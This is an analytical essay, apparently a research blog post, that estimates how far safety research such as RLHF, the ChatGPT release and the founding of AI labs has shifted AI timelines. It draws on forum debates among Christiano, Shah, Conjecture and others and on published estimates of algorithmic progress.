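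Shah asked why the author measured the effect in dollars, and why the discovery should be worth the same amount now and later. An extra $2 billion ten years from now would be only about 0.16% of the total and would bring investment forward by about three days, so a gain of fixed dollar size is worth more if it comes early. But if the discovery would attract 1% more investment whenever it came, it would bring in $12.4 billion ten years from now and save the same 20 days.

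Another version of the example supports Conjecture better. Investment has to pay for research before it affects capability, so suppose AI arrives when total spending from now on reaches some fixed sum. The shift starts at zero because the extra money hasn't bought any research yet. If spending would reach the sum in one year by default, the shift is about three days. If it would take ten years, the shift is about 17 days. The shift can approach 20 days but can't exceed that.

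This is probably the best case for the view that people underestimate the long-run effects of their actions. Someone who looked only at capabilities in the first year would see a shift of three days and miss most of the effect. The investment figures already showed the eventual size of the shift, so a better estimate would have started from them.

The example also assumes that the first $2 billion leads to proportionally larger investments every year. If the discovery attracts $2 billion once and later budgets are unaffected, the money covers less than four days of the field's current spending. But if total investment is $20 billion instead of $200 billion, the compounding version gives a shift of about six months. The new money's share of total investment, and whether the added investment keeps growing, matter much more than the compounding of 20% annual growth.

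### Christiano's half-year and the overhang

Christiano, who also commented under Conjecture's essay, thought that faster AI progress now tends to slow progress later. He thought it very plausible that making AI look one year better today would bring the overall timeline forward by half a year. Compute, investment and the training of new researchers also contribute to progress. More impressive AI can speed them up, but by less than a year, because they also take time.

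He also imagined that someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early. He guessed that the world might then have reached its 2023 level of capability in 2018, five years early, so half of the lead would have disappeared in this case too.

Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* makes a similar point about civilisation in general. If every kind of progress moves a year ahead, the lead should last, but if only some do, the others may hold them back. A research result usually advances algorithms but not chip manufacturing.

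The earlier growth rates give a rough check on Christiano's guess. If each year algorithmic efficiency triples and effective compute grows 15-fold, and hardware spending doesn't respond to better algorithms, then a year of algorithmic progress arriving at once brings every level of effective compute forward by ln 3/ln 15 years, or about five months. That is close to half a year, though Christiano didn't derive his figure this way, and hardware spending probably does respond somewhat.

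Christiano's guess was part of an argument about overhangs. He argued that if researchers avoid methods such as RLHF, people will underestimate what AI can do for longer. Progress will then be slower now, but faster and more abrupt once they realise their mistake. Using these methods early loses some time now but regains part of it later. Christiano thought later time was more valuable, because safety research becomes more useful as dangerous systems get closer. If the world loses a year now and regains half a year later, the gain offsets the loss if later time is twice as valuable.

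The result depends heavily on how much of the lead lasts. If nine-tenths of a one-year lead lasts, only a tenth of a year comes back, and that later time would have to be ten times as valuable to make up for the year lost. Christiano thought that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, but less harmful than people would guess if they ignored the time that comes back.

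Conjecture had answered the overhang argument in its essay by saying that no clear line separates closing an overhang from discovering a new capability, so closing one also speeds up AI. Shah couldn't see why this was a rebuttal, since Christiano's point was that the same work has both effects. Shah seems right, because Christiano had accepted that closing an overhang has a downside, and Conjecture's answer doesn't show how large that downside is compared with the benefit.

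The cautious commenter's more useful reply described two extreme cases. If an overhang is the only thing keeping the world from AGI, closing it brings AGI forward by however long it would otherwise have stayed open, and none of that time is lost again later. At the other extreme, a button instantly does half of the remaining research, but no more research happens until the default world has caught up, so AGI arrives on the original date. Real cases fall in between. The commenter thought closing an overhang is clearly good only if it would almost certainly have closed anyway and closing it early doesn't attract more investment or lead to new ideas.

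Someone from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, replied to Christiano with some evidence. The group had compared two models of technological progress. In the first, progress follows an underlying trend that depends only on time. A large advance is luck and doesn't help predict the distant future, so the lead it creates disappears. In the second, there is no such trend and advances of random size accumulate, so a lead lasts.

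In data on AI and other technologies, large advances didn't seem to affect the later percentage rate of progress. If that's right, the slowdown Christiano expected doesn't usually happen, and leads mostly persist. But the work was unpublished and very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. The technologies in it had also mostly grown exponentially, so it provides little evidence about what happens when growth starts to level off. It is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that half of every lead disappears.

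### When a shift grows, holds or fades

Suppose a research result puts the field 30 days ahead, and AI would otherwise arrive in five years. The final shift depends on what else is true:

| Assumption | Final shift |
|---|---|
| The speed of progress depends only on the level reached, and nobody else finds the result | 30 days |
| Research input grows on its own schedule, with pn = 0.2 | 11 days |
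| Research input shrinks, with pn = −0.1 | 49 days |
| Other inputs hold progress back as much as Christiano guessed | 15 days |
| Growth is exponential, and another lab would have found the result before AI arrived | About 0 days |
| Progress is otherwise steady, but the result also makes all later research 1% faster | 48 days |

Each row changes one assumption, but in practice several will apply together. For example, growth in the field can shrink a lead while the result enlarges it by speeding up research.

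None of these rows comes close to the large shift in Conjecture's graph, but a big enough increase in the rate of research would. The 30-day lead would become a one-year shift only if the result also made all AI research about 23% faster for the rest of the period and nobody else would have found an equivalent in that time.

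## How have people estimated the shift from safety research with simple arithmetic?

All of these shifts start from a lead of 30 days, but we still need to estimate how large a lead real research creates. Safety researchers have tried to do this for their own work, mostly in forum comments, with arithmetic short enough to check by hand.

### Christiano's three factors

Christiano's calculation compares the harm that safety research does by speeding up AI with the good that it does for safety. It multiplies three numbers:

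- safety researchers' share of the field, which he puts at 1% to 10%
- how much a safety researcher speeds up AI relative to a capabilities researcher, which he puts at 10%
- how bad it is to get AI a month sooner relative to how good a month of the safety community's work is, which he puts at 10

The product is 1% to 10%, so if he is right, faster AI cancels that share of the value of safety research.

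The first two numbers alone give a timeline shift. At the low end, the safety community makes the whole field 0.1% faster, so each month of its work brings AI forward by about 44 minutes. At the high end, each month brings AI forward by about seven hours. If none of that lead fades, ten years of safety research brings AI forward by four days to five weeks.

Simple arithmetic can produce the third number, even though it looks high. If AI arrives a month sooner, the safety community loses a month of work at the size it would have reached by then. A community that grows 26% a year is ten times as large after ten years, so losing that last month means losing as much work as today's community does in ten months. Someone who also wants the time for regulation would choose a higher number.

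The available counts put the share near the low end. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, just under 2% of the company's roughly 400 staff at the time. That is only one team, and many of the 400 weren't researchers, so the share of researchers working on safety was probably higher. The count of 2021 papers gave 1.1% to 1.5%.

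Most of the disagreement is about the second number. The cost rises in proportion to it:

| Effect relative to a capabilities researcher | Cost if the share is 1% | Cost if the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% of the work's value | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

With Christiano's other two numbers, safety research does more harm than good only if a safety researcher speeds up AI more than a capabilities researcher does. If the share is 1%, the safety researcher's effect has to be more than ten times as large. So nobody needs to choose between 5% and 20% to decide whether typical safety research is worth doing. The bottom right corner is also more extreme than it looks, because if a tenth of the field's researchers each had ten times the effect of the others, they would account for over half of all AI progress.

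In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer thread, Christiano explained why he thought the effect is small. He said that even if he tried full-time to push the field forward, he would be a small part of that effort, and he wasn't trying. He was a much larger part of the work that people would miss if AI came sooner. When someone asked how his research might prove harmful, he listed five possibilities in rough order of plausibility, with hastening dangerous AI last.

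Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, replied that this might underestimate safety researchers. If they are broadly right about AI, they are probably right about some important things that the rest of the field gets wrong. A small group with that advantage could contribute as much as a far larger part of the field, which could put the second number well above 1.

After ChatGPT came out, Christiano accepted that something like this had happened. He thought most of safety researchers' clever ideas are irrelevant to progress, because the field already overrates clever ideas and underrates spending money on bigger models. Safety people who sped up AI did so mostly by correcting that mistake early, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But he didn't regard this as a side effect of safety research, since the people involved expected GPT-3 to be a big capabilities advance and built it on purpose.

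Whether to include GPT-3 in the estimate depends on the decision being made. Someone choosing between two safety projects can leave it out, but it should probably be included when deciding whether to recruit more people into AI safety, because some recruits will go on to build more capable models.

The second number is also an average, and a few people may account for most of it. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, sped up progress by some tenths of a percent and moved powerful AI a few days closer. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three and a half years is about four days. But 0.3% is three times the low end of his estimate for the whole safety community, so either the high end is closer to the truth or his own effect was far from typical.

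The number also varies between kinds of research. In the discussion where Christiano talked about GPT-3, another researcher could not name any leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. The same researcher pointed out that making image models resistant to deliberately misleading inputs lowers their ordinary accuracy. Christiano objected that companies can't use unreliable AI in many products, so research that makes it reliable makes it more valuable. The other researcher was talking about accuracy, while Christiano was talking about commercial value, which affects AI timelines only if it leads to more investment or research.

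Christiano has also given reasons to lower his result. He guessed that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and progress also needs computing power. The same discount would reduce the harm from safety research to between 0.3% and 3% of the research's value. If half of any lead later disappears, as he guessed elsewhere, the harm halves too. But the discount for duplication is doubtful if Barnes is right, since people who see something the rest of the field has missed aren't duplicating anyone's work.

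Christiano complained that he had not seen reasonable rough calculations from people who worry about capabilities externalities. To explain his own view, he compared two projects. The first produces one unit of safety progress and no capabilities progress, and the second produces ten units of safety progress and one of capabilities progress. A unit of either kind of progress takes about the same labour. He preferred the second project, although someone trying to minimise capabilities progress per unit of safety progress would choose the first.

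This follows from his three factors. If safety researchers are 1% of the field, a month of progress by the whole field takes about a hundred times as much labour as a month of safety research, but does ten times as much harm as the safety research does good. One unit of capabilities progress then cancels about 0.1 units of safety. If safety researchers are 10% of the field, it cancels about one unit. In either case, the second project is worth at least nine units after subtracting the harm, compared with one for the first.

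### From $10 billion to a few weeks

The 2023 argument about ChatGPT counted money instead of people. Christiano thought his critic's figure of $10 billion in extra investment was totally unreasonable and asked how much investment there was altogether.

The critic guessed that investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. Investment might vary by 50% between years, and half of that variation might depend on which products succeeded. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that.

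Christiano had objected that if every important event got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the variation in investment. He later corrected himself, because the squares of independent effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². The critic admitted making a similar mistake.

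Once Christiano saw how broadly the critic defined AI investment, he was willing to accept an increase of $10 billion, or 2% to 5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He guessed one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole.

He didn't write out the steps, but his guess about extra researchers gives similar figures if it also holds for money. Investment that is 2% to 5% higher would then speed up progress by 0.6% to 1.5%, which saves two to six days a year. That adds up to roughly one to two weeks over three years, or three to eight weeks over ten. The total therefore depends heavily on how long the extra investment lasts, which neither of them estimated.

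The critic's own figure was 8 to 16 weeks. They thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, making it 3 to 5 times as harmful per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of the increase presumably came from the critic's two other reasons, that the extra investment would attract more and that there was a small chance ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

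The multiplier of 3 to 5 rests on the critic's earlier guess that a dollar of AGI research speeds up AGI ten times as much as a dollar spent on AI applications. If a fraction f of existing investment already goes to AGI research, a new dollar of AGI research has 10/(1 + 9f) times the effect of an average dollar. A multiplier of 5 means that f is about 11%, and a multiplier of 3 means about 26%. People could roughly check these fractions against company budgets. The factor of ten is much harder to check, and the critic called it a random guess.

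Another commenter doubted the estimate of total AI investment. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, paid staff $300,000 on average and spent twice as much on equipment as on salaries, each would have to employ about 55,000 people on AI, out of total headcounts of about 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter thought $50 billion for the major companies combined was more likely. Adding the critic's $100 billion for startups and other new organisations gives $150 billion, which raises ChatGPT's $10 billion to nearly 7% of the total. A smaller estimate of AI investment makes the release look more important, unless the $10 billion estimate also falls.

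The critic did revise one input after seeing data. After the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, the critic raised their own estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. Revising upward was reasonable, but nobody said how many dollars of investment a million users are worth.

The effect of a race was even harder to put into numbers. The critic expected regulation to be much more difficult with both Google and Microsoft committed to AI. Someone replied that such large companies might welcome regulation, because they can afford to comply with it and smaller competitors can't. Such regulation could slow AI down, so it is uncertain whether a race would speed AI up or slow it down overall.

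RLHF accounts for only part of any shift from ChatGPT. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would be 4 to 8 weeks or more. Christiano thought training on good examples of conversations would have had a very similar effect, so his figure for RLHF would be close to zero, even before accounting for the possibility that others would soon have developed RLHF.

The arithmetic showed that Christiano and the critic mostly meant different things by "AI investment" when they seemed to disagree about the $10 billion. Their estimates in weeks still differed by about a factor of five, and they could explain why. Neither changed the other's mind about the multiplier or the race, because they had no data on either.

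The investment figures are now out of date. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Not all of this spending is for AI, and it leaves out startups and most salaries, so it isn't directly comparable with the critic's total. But $10 billion is only about 1.4% of $725 billion, which at Christiano's rate would mean a shift of about five days.

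The growth in spending since 2023 fits both the critic's account and Christiano's, so it doesn't show that the critic was right. If ChatGPT caused even 5% of the increase planned for 2026, that would be about $16 billion in one year, more than the critic's original figure for the whole release. But Christiano expected GPT-4 to correct people's beliefs about language models anyway. If he was right, most of the same spending would have followed a few months later.

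### Did safety researchers speed up AI by years?

People make much larger estimates when they count the founding of companies. In another forum discussion in 2023, one commenter argued that alignment ideas, and the effective altruism and rationality communities that spread them, played a substantial role in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter thought this probably had quite a large effect on timelines.

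One person estimated the speedup at around five years, averaged over the possibilities. Another was surprised that it was so low, having thought people believed 10 to 40 years. The commenter who started the discussion gave only about a 3% chance that it was more than a decade. One argument against larger figures was that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so somebody would have tried today's methods within ten years anyway.

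Five years is 50 to 500 times the shift that Christiano's first two factors give for a decade of safety research. No plausible change to the share of researchers could account for that difference. Most of the difference comes from counting the labs themselves, which his 10% was not meant to cover.

The person who gave five years didn't explain their estimate. The most detailed argument in the discussion came from someone who expected less than four years. They granted, for the sake of argument, that the safety community had made people start working seriously on AGI ten years early. Without that community, the video game industry would still have paid for better graphics chips, which also suit AI. Whoever eventually tried training large models would have had much better hardware and made the easy discoveries faster, so the field would have made up most of the ten-year delay by the time AGI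 arrived.

This argument works only if most progress came from hardware and from trying many things on it. The same person acknowledged that if progress had required a long series of ideas, each depending on the last, better chips would not have helped people catch up nearly as fast. They thought hardware and experimentation fitted the history of the field better, but didn't estimate how much progress came from each source.

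Another commenter estimated that Anthropic alone had shortened timelines by three to five months, mostly because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had probably come out earlier than they would have without it. Someone replied that it was a big leap to go from a product arriving some months early to transformative AI arriving the same number of months early. That seems right, because an early release doesn't bring chip factories or trained researchers forward by the same amount. Christiano and his critic had put the entire effect of ChatGPT at 16 weeks at most, and releasing it earlier should have less effect than releasing it at all.

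After Anthropic had caught up with the older labs, a commenter and a critic disagreed about whether such effects belong in the estimate. The commenter argued, much as Christiano had, that safety researchers are a small part of AI capabilities research and a much larger part of safety research, so their effect on safety is probably more important. The critic answered that OpenAI and Anthropic alone accounted for a huge proportion of the past decade's progress in capabilities, and that both had close ties to safety researchers. The critic thought any estimate that leaves out safety researchers' role in helping to create these labs would be very far off.

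Including the labs could reverse Christiano's result. As an invented example, suppose the safety community was responsible for 20% of AI progress over the decade. If a month of acceleration is ten times as bad as a month of safety work is good, the harm is twice the value of the work. But anyone who counts the harm from the labs also has to count what they did for safety. The person who expected a speedup of less than four years made this point in 2023, and thought a speedup of a few years might have been worth it to have several leading labs that at least claim to care about the problem.

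It can also be hard to tell whether work at a lab was safety research. In a recorded conversation, Dario Amodei, who ran a safety team at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, agreed with a colleague that the team had worked on scaling up language models because it thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. Christiano's distinction between side effects and deliberate advances doesn't fit this case well, because the team deliberately advanced capabilities for the sake of safety.

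The commenter in the later exchange accepted that safety people had helped create the labs, but thought this was weak evidence about the effect of anyone joining the field now. In 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing extensively about AGI, few others took it seriously, so he accounted for much of the discussion. For years, safety people were a small share of AI researchers but a much larger share of those who believed in AGI. Now many researchers at the big labs believe in it, so one more person convinced by a friend to work on safety adds much less.

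The critic replied that most of these researchers talk about AGI because doing so has become socially acceptable. The critic also argued that people who think for themselves about advanced AI still speed it up by working out what to build next, and that Anthropic caught up partly because its staff took recursive self-improvement more seriously than staff elsewhere. This argument was probably stronger when fewer labs were openly pursuing recursive self-improvement. OpenAI, for example, now publicly aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

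The commenter's distinction between past and present holds either way. The safety community could have shifted timelines by years in total even if the next safety researcher would shift them by only hours, and someone deciding whether to join the field needs the estimate for the next researcher.

The critic also said that Barnes, whose 2021 reply to Christiano had come up in the exchange, underestimates how much METR contributes to acceleration. Barnes founded METR, the nonprofit that produced the time-horizon measurements, to measure what AI systems can do. The critic gave no figure and didn't say how METR speeds up AI. METR's tests might help developers improve the abilities they measure, a possibility another forum commenter has raised about tests and benchmarks in general. Investors might also spend more after seeing a steep trend. An estimate for METR would need evidence that developers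 trained their models differently, or raised more money, because of its results.

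## How large are single research results, and how soon would others have found them?

To estimate how much a particular result shifted timelines, we also need to know how large the result was and how long everyone else would have needed to find it or something equally good. Researchers have measured the size of a few famous advances. There is much less evidence on how soon others would have found them, although this often matters more than size.

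### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually measure the size of a result by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the new method. If a method lets developers reach the same test score with half the computation, its gain is 2. Dividing the logarithm of the gain by the field's growth rate converts it to time, as with the 10% gain earlier.

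Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated gains from the historical record. They gathered results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use about 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. For each model they needed its size, the amount of text it trained on, its publication date and how well it predicted text in standard test collections. They fitted a scaling law, which is an equation for prediction error:

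L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The error L falls towards a floor E as the number of adjustable values in the model, N, and the amount of training data, D, grow. To represent better algorithms, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that rise exponentially with the year, so a billion adjustable values count for more in 2020 than in 2015. The best-fitting factors imply that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

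They used the same data to estimate the gain from the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. The estimate was 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. They describe this gain as nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published scaling rules for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data, but the rules put too much into the model. A DeepMind team corrected them in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. Ho and colleagues also calculated that this correction cuts the computation needed by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models.

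This method provides little information about smaller advances, and Ho and colleagues recommend experiments for those. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 1.5. They used other people's work to estimate a factor of about 2 for mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each piece of text.

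Methods that developers apply after the main training run can also produce large gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists an estimated gain of about 10 for early reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. This gain doesn't account for the higher cost of running these models.

Two years of algorithmic progress isn't a two-year shift in timelines, because developers also buy more computation. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling every six months. Combined with their own 8.4 months for algorithms, effective compute doubles about every three and a half months, and the gains convert as follows:

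| Advance | Gain | Months of algorithmic progress | Months of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | 24 (14 to 46) | 10 (6 to 19) |
| Revised scaling rules | 2 to 4 | 8 to 17 | 3.5 to 7 |
| Mixture of experts | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Early reasoning models | about 10 | 28 | 12 |
| Most single components | below 1.5 | below 5 | below 2 |

The last column is the shift if nobody else would have found the advance and hardware spending would have been the same without it.

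Developers adopted all of these methods widely, so their effects are weak evidence about a typical paper. Hobbhahn and Räuker counted about 35,000 papers on machine learning and AI in 2021. If each had contributed equally to a year of progress, each would have contributed 15 minutes. The transformer was worth ten months, so an average is nearly useless for judging a particular paper. That judgment depends on the chance that the paper turns out to be one of the few big ones.

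Adding up separate estimates also exaggerates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains they had measured separately, including the gain from switching to the transformer, they got a factor of 21.7. When they made all the changes together, the gain was only a factor of 7.9. If each separate gain were converted into a shift in time, the sum of those shifts would be about 50% too high.

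### Gains that grow with scale

The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one step at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a fairly high error and 29 times as efficient at a lower error, which takes more computation to reach. Extending the curves gave an advantage of 77 times at the scale of 2017 and, for an early transformer using the old scaling rules, 352 times at the scale of 2023.

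This complicates the idea of a level gain. If researchers had never found anything better than the LSTM, and training budgets had still grown about fourfold a year, then on these figures their models would have been about three years behind in 2017 and more than four years behind in 2023. The gap grows without any further discovery because the same discovery helps more as computation increases.

An early advance can end up larger than it first looked because the method scales better, not because of exponential growth in general. The benefit of smaller changes didn't grow this way, as removing several post-2017 improvements at once barely changed how the transformer scaled.

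Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the results to training runs many thousands of times larger. They acknowledge that their totals are sensitive to the measured slope for LSTMs and that better tuning might narrow the gap.

Scale also affects who can make a discovery. An improvement that looks minor in a small experiment may help a lot in a large one, so researchers without much computation may try it and drop it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, suggests that this is partly why the error in the 2020 scaling rules lasted two years. The error made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. If that's right, someone who found the correction in 2020 would have been two years ahead of others, but the correction would have been of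 little use for most of that time.

### How fast do algorithms improve overall?

To convert a gain into days, we also need the speed of progress in the rest of the field. Published estimates differ a lot.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at two- to sixfold a year and growth in the training compute of the largest models at about fivefold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, based on how time horizons rise with computation within two families of models. Epoch AI lists a main estimate of sixfold for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a common scale. Epoch AI's essay, whose author also worked on the 2024 study, gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the answer is between 2 and 50.

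At the low end, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a September 2026 experiment that trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both gave a gain of about 1.57-fold a year, or roughly 15-fold over the period, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would suggest.

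Here is what each estimate implies for a 10% gain:

| Estimate | Based on | Yearly improvement | Shift if only algorithms improve | Shift if compute also grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× | 77 days | 17 days |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extended to large models | 2.1× | 47 days | 15 days |
| Ho and colleagues | Published models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 35 days | 13 days |
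| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5× | 28 days | 12 days |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many tests | 6× | 19 days | 10 days |
| Epoch AI | Author's guess for all training | 10× | 15 days | 9 days |

The highest yearly rate is more than six times the lowest, but the shifts in the last column differ by only a factor of two. This is because the formula uses the logarithm of the yearly rate, and growth in computation makes up much of the total whichever estimate is right. The disagreement therefore matters little when estimating the shift from a small advance.

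The rate of efficiency progress matters much more for other questions, such as whether AI research could accelerate without more chips or people. Tadepalli finds that learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about that question, while learning everything else in his model would remove only 24%.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the estimates measure different things. Better training data reduces the computation a model needs, so most methods count it as algorithmic progress even if nobody has improved an algorithm. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term is misleading when it covers all progress not explained by more computation. Ho and colleagues say their method can't separate better data from better use of data.

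The 2026 experiment supports Beren, but only for small models. Its write-up suggests that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room for lower-quality text. According to the write-up, many improvements to training methods also made very large runs possible, a benefit that tests on a small model can't show.

Scale is another reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imagines a field that switches to the transformer in 2018 and then only builds bigger ones until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold with size, that growth counts as a further tenfold improvement in algorithms under the historical method, even though nobody has had a new idea since 2018.

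Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63% a year as they get bigger when measured against LSTMs, but they are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size, so progress against that baseline is zero. Shift estimates therefore have to use the same baseline for the gain and the growth rate. Dividing the gain over today's transformers by a growth rate measured against LSTMs underestimates the shift.

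The historical data also have statistical problems. The 2024 study assumed that every lab had equally good algorithms at any given time. If the labs that train the largest models also have the best methods, it's hard to tell whether a model improved because of its size or its methods. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its original value, and Epoch AI's essay calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

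Simpler methods have too little data. One compares two models with similar scores to see how much less computation the newer one used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds improvements of anywhere from twofold to 400-fold a year this way, with a median of about tenfold, and calls the method quite unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the computation. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be 240-million-fold.

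Company insiders may count differently. Dario Amodei has guessed that algorithmic progress is about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that such figures include some progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Their work is valuable, but if the company counts it as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as growth in computation, its total is too high. The author admits having no experience training language models and is unsure what Amodei meant.

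### How much the wait matters

Under exponential growth, a research advance loses nearly all of its effect on AI timelines if someone else would have found it before AI arrived. The expected shift is therefore roughly the full shift multiplied by the probability that nobody else would have found the advance by then.

Suppose AI arrives five years after an advance as large as the transformer, worth ten months, and that the chance of somebody else finding the advance is the same every month. If others would have taken one year on average, the chance that they still would not have found it after five years is less than 1%, and the expected shift is about two days. The expected shift rises to about eight weeks if the average wait is three years, and to about six months if it is ten years.

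The advance is the same size in all three cases. Misjudging by a few years when others would have found the result changes the answer by a factor of nearly 100, far more than any choice among the yearly rates. This leaves out lasting effects, such as extra investment or a change in what the field works on, which would raise the minimum shift.

History gives some reason to expect that others would soon have found the same result. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that several people normally make the same scientific discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Merton thought that rivals would also have made many of the discoveries that have only one discoverer if they had not dropped their work when they heard the news.

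But independent discoveries of the same result can come many years apart. Newton worked out his calculus about a decade before Leibniz, and Darwin thought of natural selection about twenty years before Wallace. In the example above, a wait that long would preserve most of the shift.

Modern research on scooped papers can measure shorter gaps. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used a public database to identify teams racing to work out the structure of the same protein. The losing teams were only slightly less likely to publish, so the world would have had most of these structures soon anyway. But Hill and Stein chose cases where a race was under way, and a protein is a target that several labs can see in advance. Their finding may not apply to new training methods, because labs can't race to develop a method they haven't thought of.

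### Would others have adopted RLHF?

In the 2023 argument about ChatGPT, Christiano and his critic disagreed about how soon others would have found RLHF, as well as about money. Christiano was sure that somebody would have used RLHF once it became commercially important. He pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Christiano expected Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and built either RLHF or something just as good.

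The critic did not think Schulman was a good test of whether others would have developed RLHF independently, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. The only other lab with a working RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The critic wanted to see a lab with no such connections develop it.

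This is a reasonable standard of evidence, but it would miss a different method that did the same job, such as training on example conversations, which Christiano considered about as good as RLHF. He thought that if the field had never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that some cruder method worked equally well.

The evidence on substitutes for RLHF was suggestive at best. OpenAI had released one model trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Someone who used OpenAI's models most days found that the first improved on the original GPT-3 much more than the second improved on the first. But the first was also built on a stronger underlying model than the original GPT-3, so the comparison doesn't show how well imitation works on its own.

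The critic's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which reportedly had no RLHF and behaved so badly in public that the critic considered it unviable as a product. Another commenter blamed poor training data, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Someone else suggested that RLHF might mainly prevent bad answers and do little to improve good ones. That would explain both observations, and it supports the critic's view, since a company's decision to release a chatbot can depend on its worst answers.

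Christiano seems right that RLHF or a substitute would have come eventually, and the critic's case is compatible with that. Both needed to estimate how much later it would have come. Christiano suggested asking how many dollars of investment had moved forward and by how long, but neither gave a length of time. There is also no good estimate of how large an advance RLHF was. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it among the changes that efficiency doesn't really measure.

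### Did chain-of-thought prompting spread too slowly?

Conjecture claimed that AI Dungeon users discovered chain-of-thought prompting before it spread more widely, and that this delay "drastically" slowed progress. Shah asked for a reason to believe the delay had that effect, and another commenter disputed most of the story.

According to this commenter, the technique became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, around the time of Google's PaLM. The commenter argued that researchers working on mathematical problems would have tried it without hearing about AI Dungeon, and that people inside the labs had discussed it many times. The commenter thought the delay had almost no effect on timelines, apart from any delay in investment, and doubted that training models to reason in steps had added much capability, since ChatGPT did not seem to use it.

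Conjecture replied that several sources had told it the AI Dungeon story, and that people had kept the idea from spreading for a significant time. It said labs had trained models, including PaLM, on worked steps, and argued that better results had attracted customers and investors. It conceded that it did not know how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT.

The commenter's doubt about the technique now looks mistaken. Reasoning models write out long chains of steps, and a gain of about 10 would put them among the largest advances in the table above. But this doesn't show that the delay slowed progress much. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, about two years after chain-of-thought prompting became widely known, so most of the work came after the idea had spread. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

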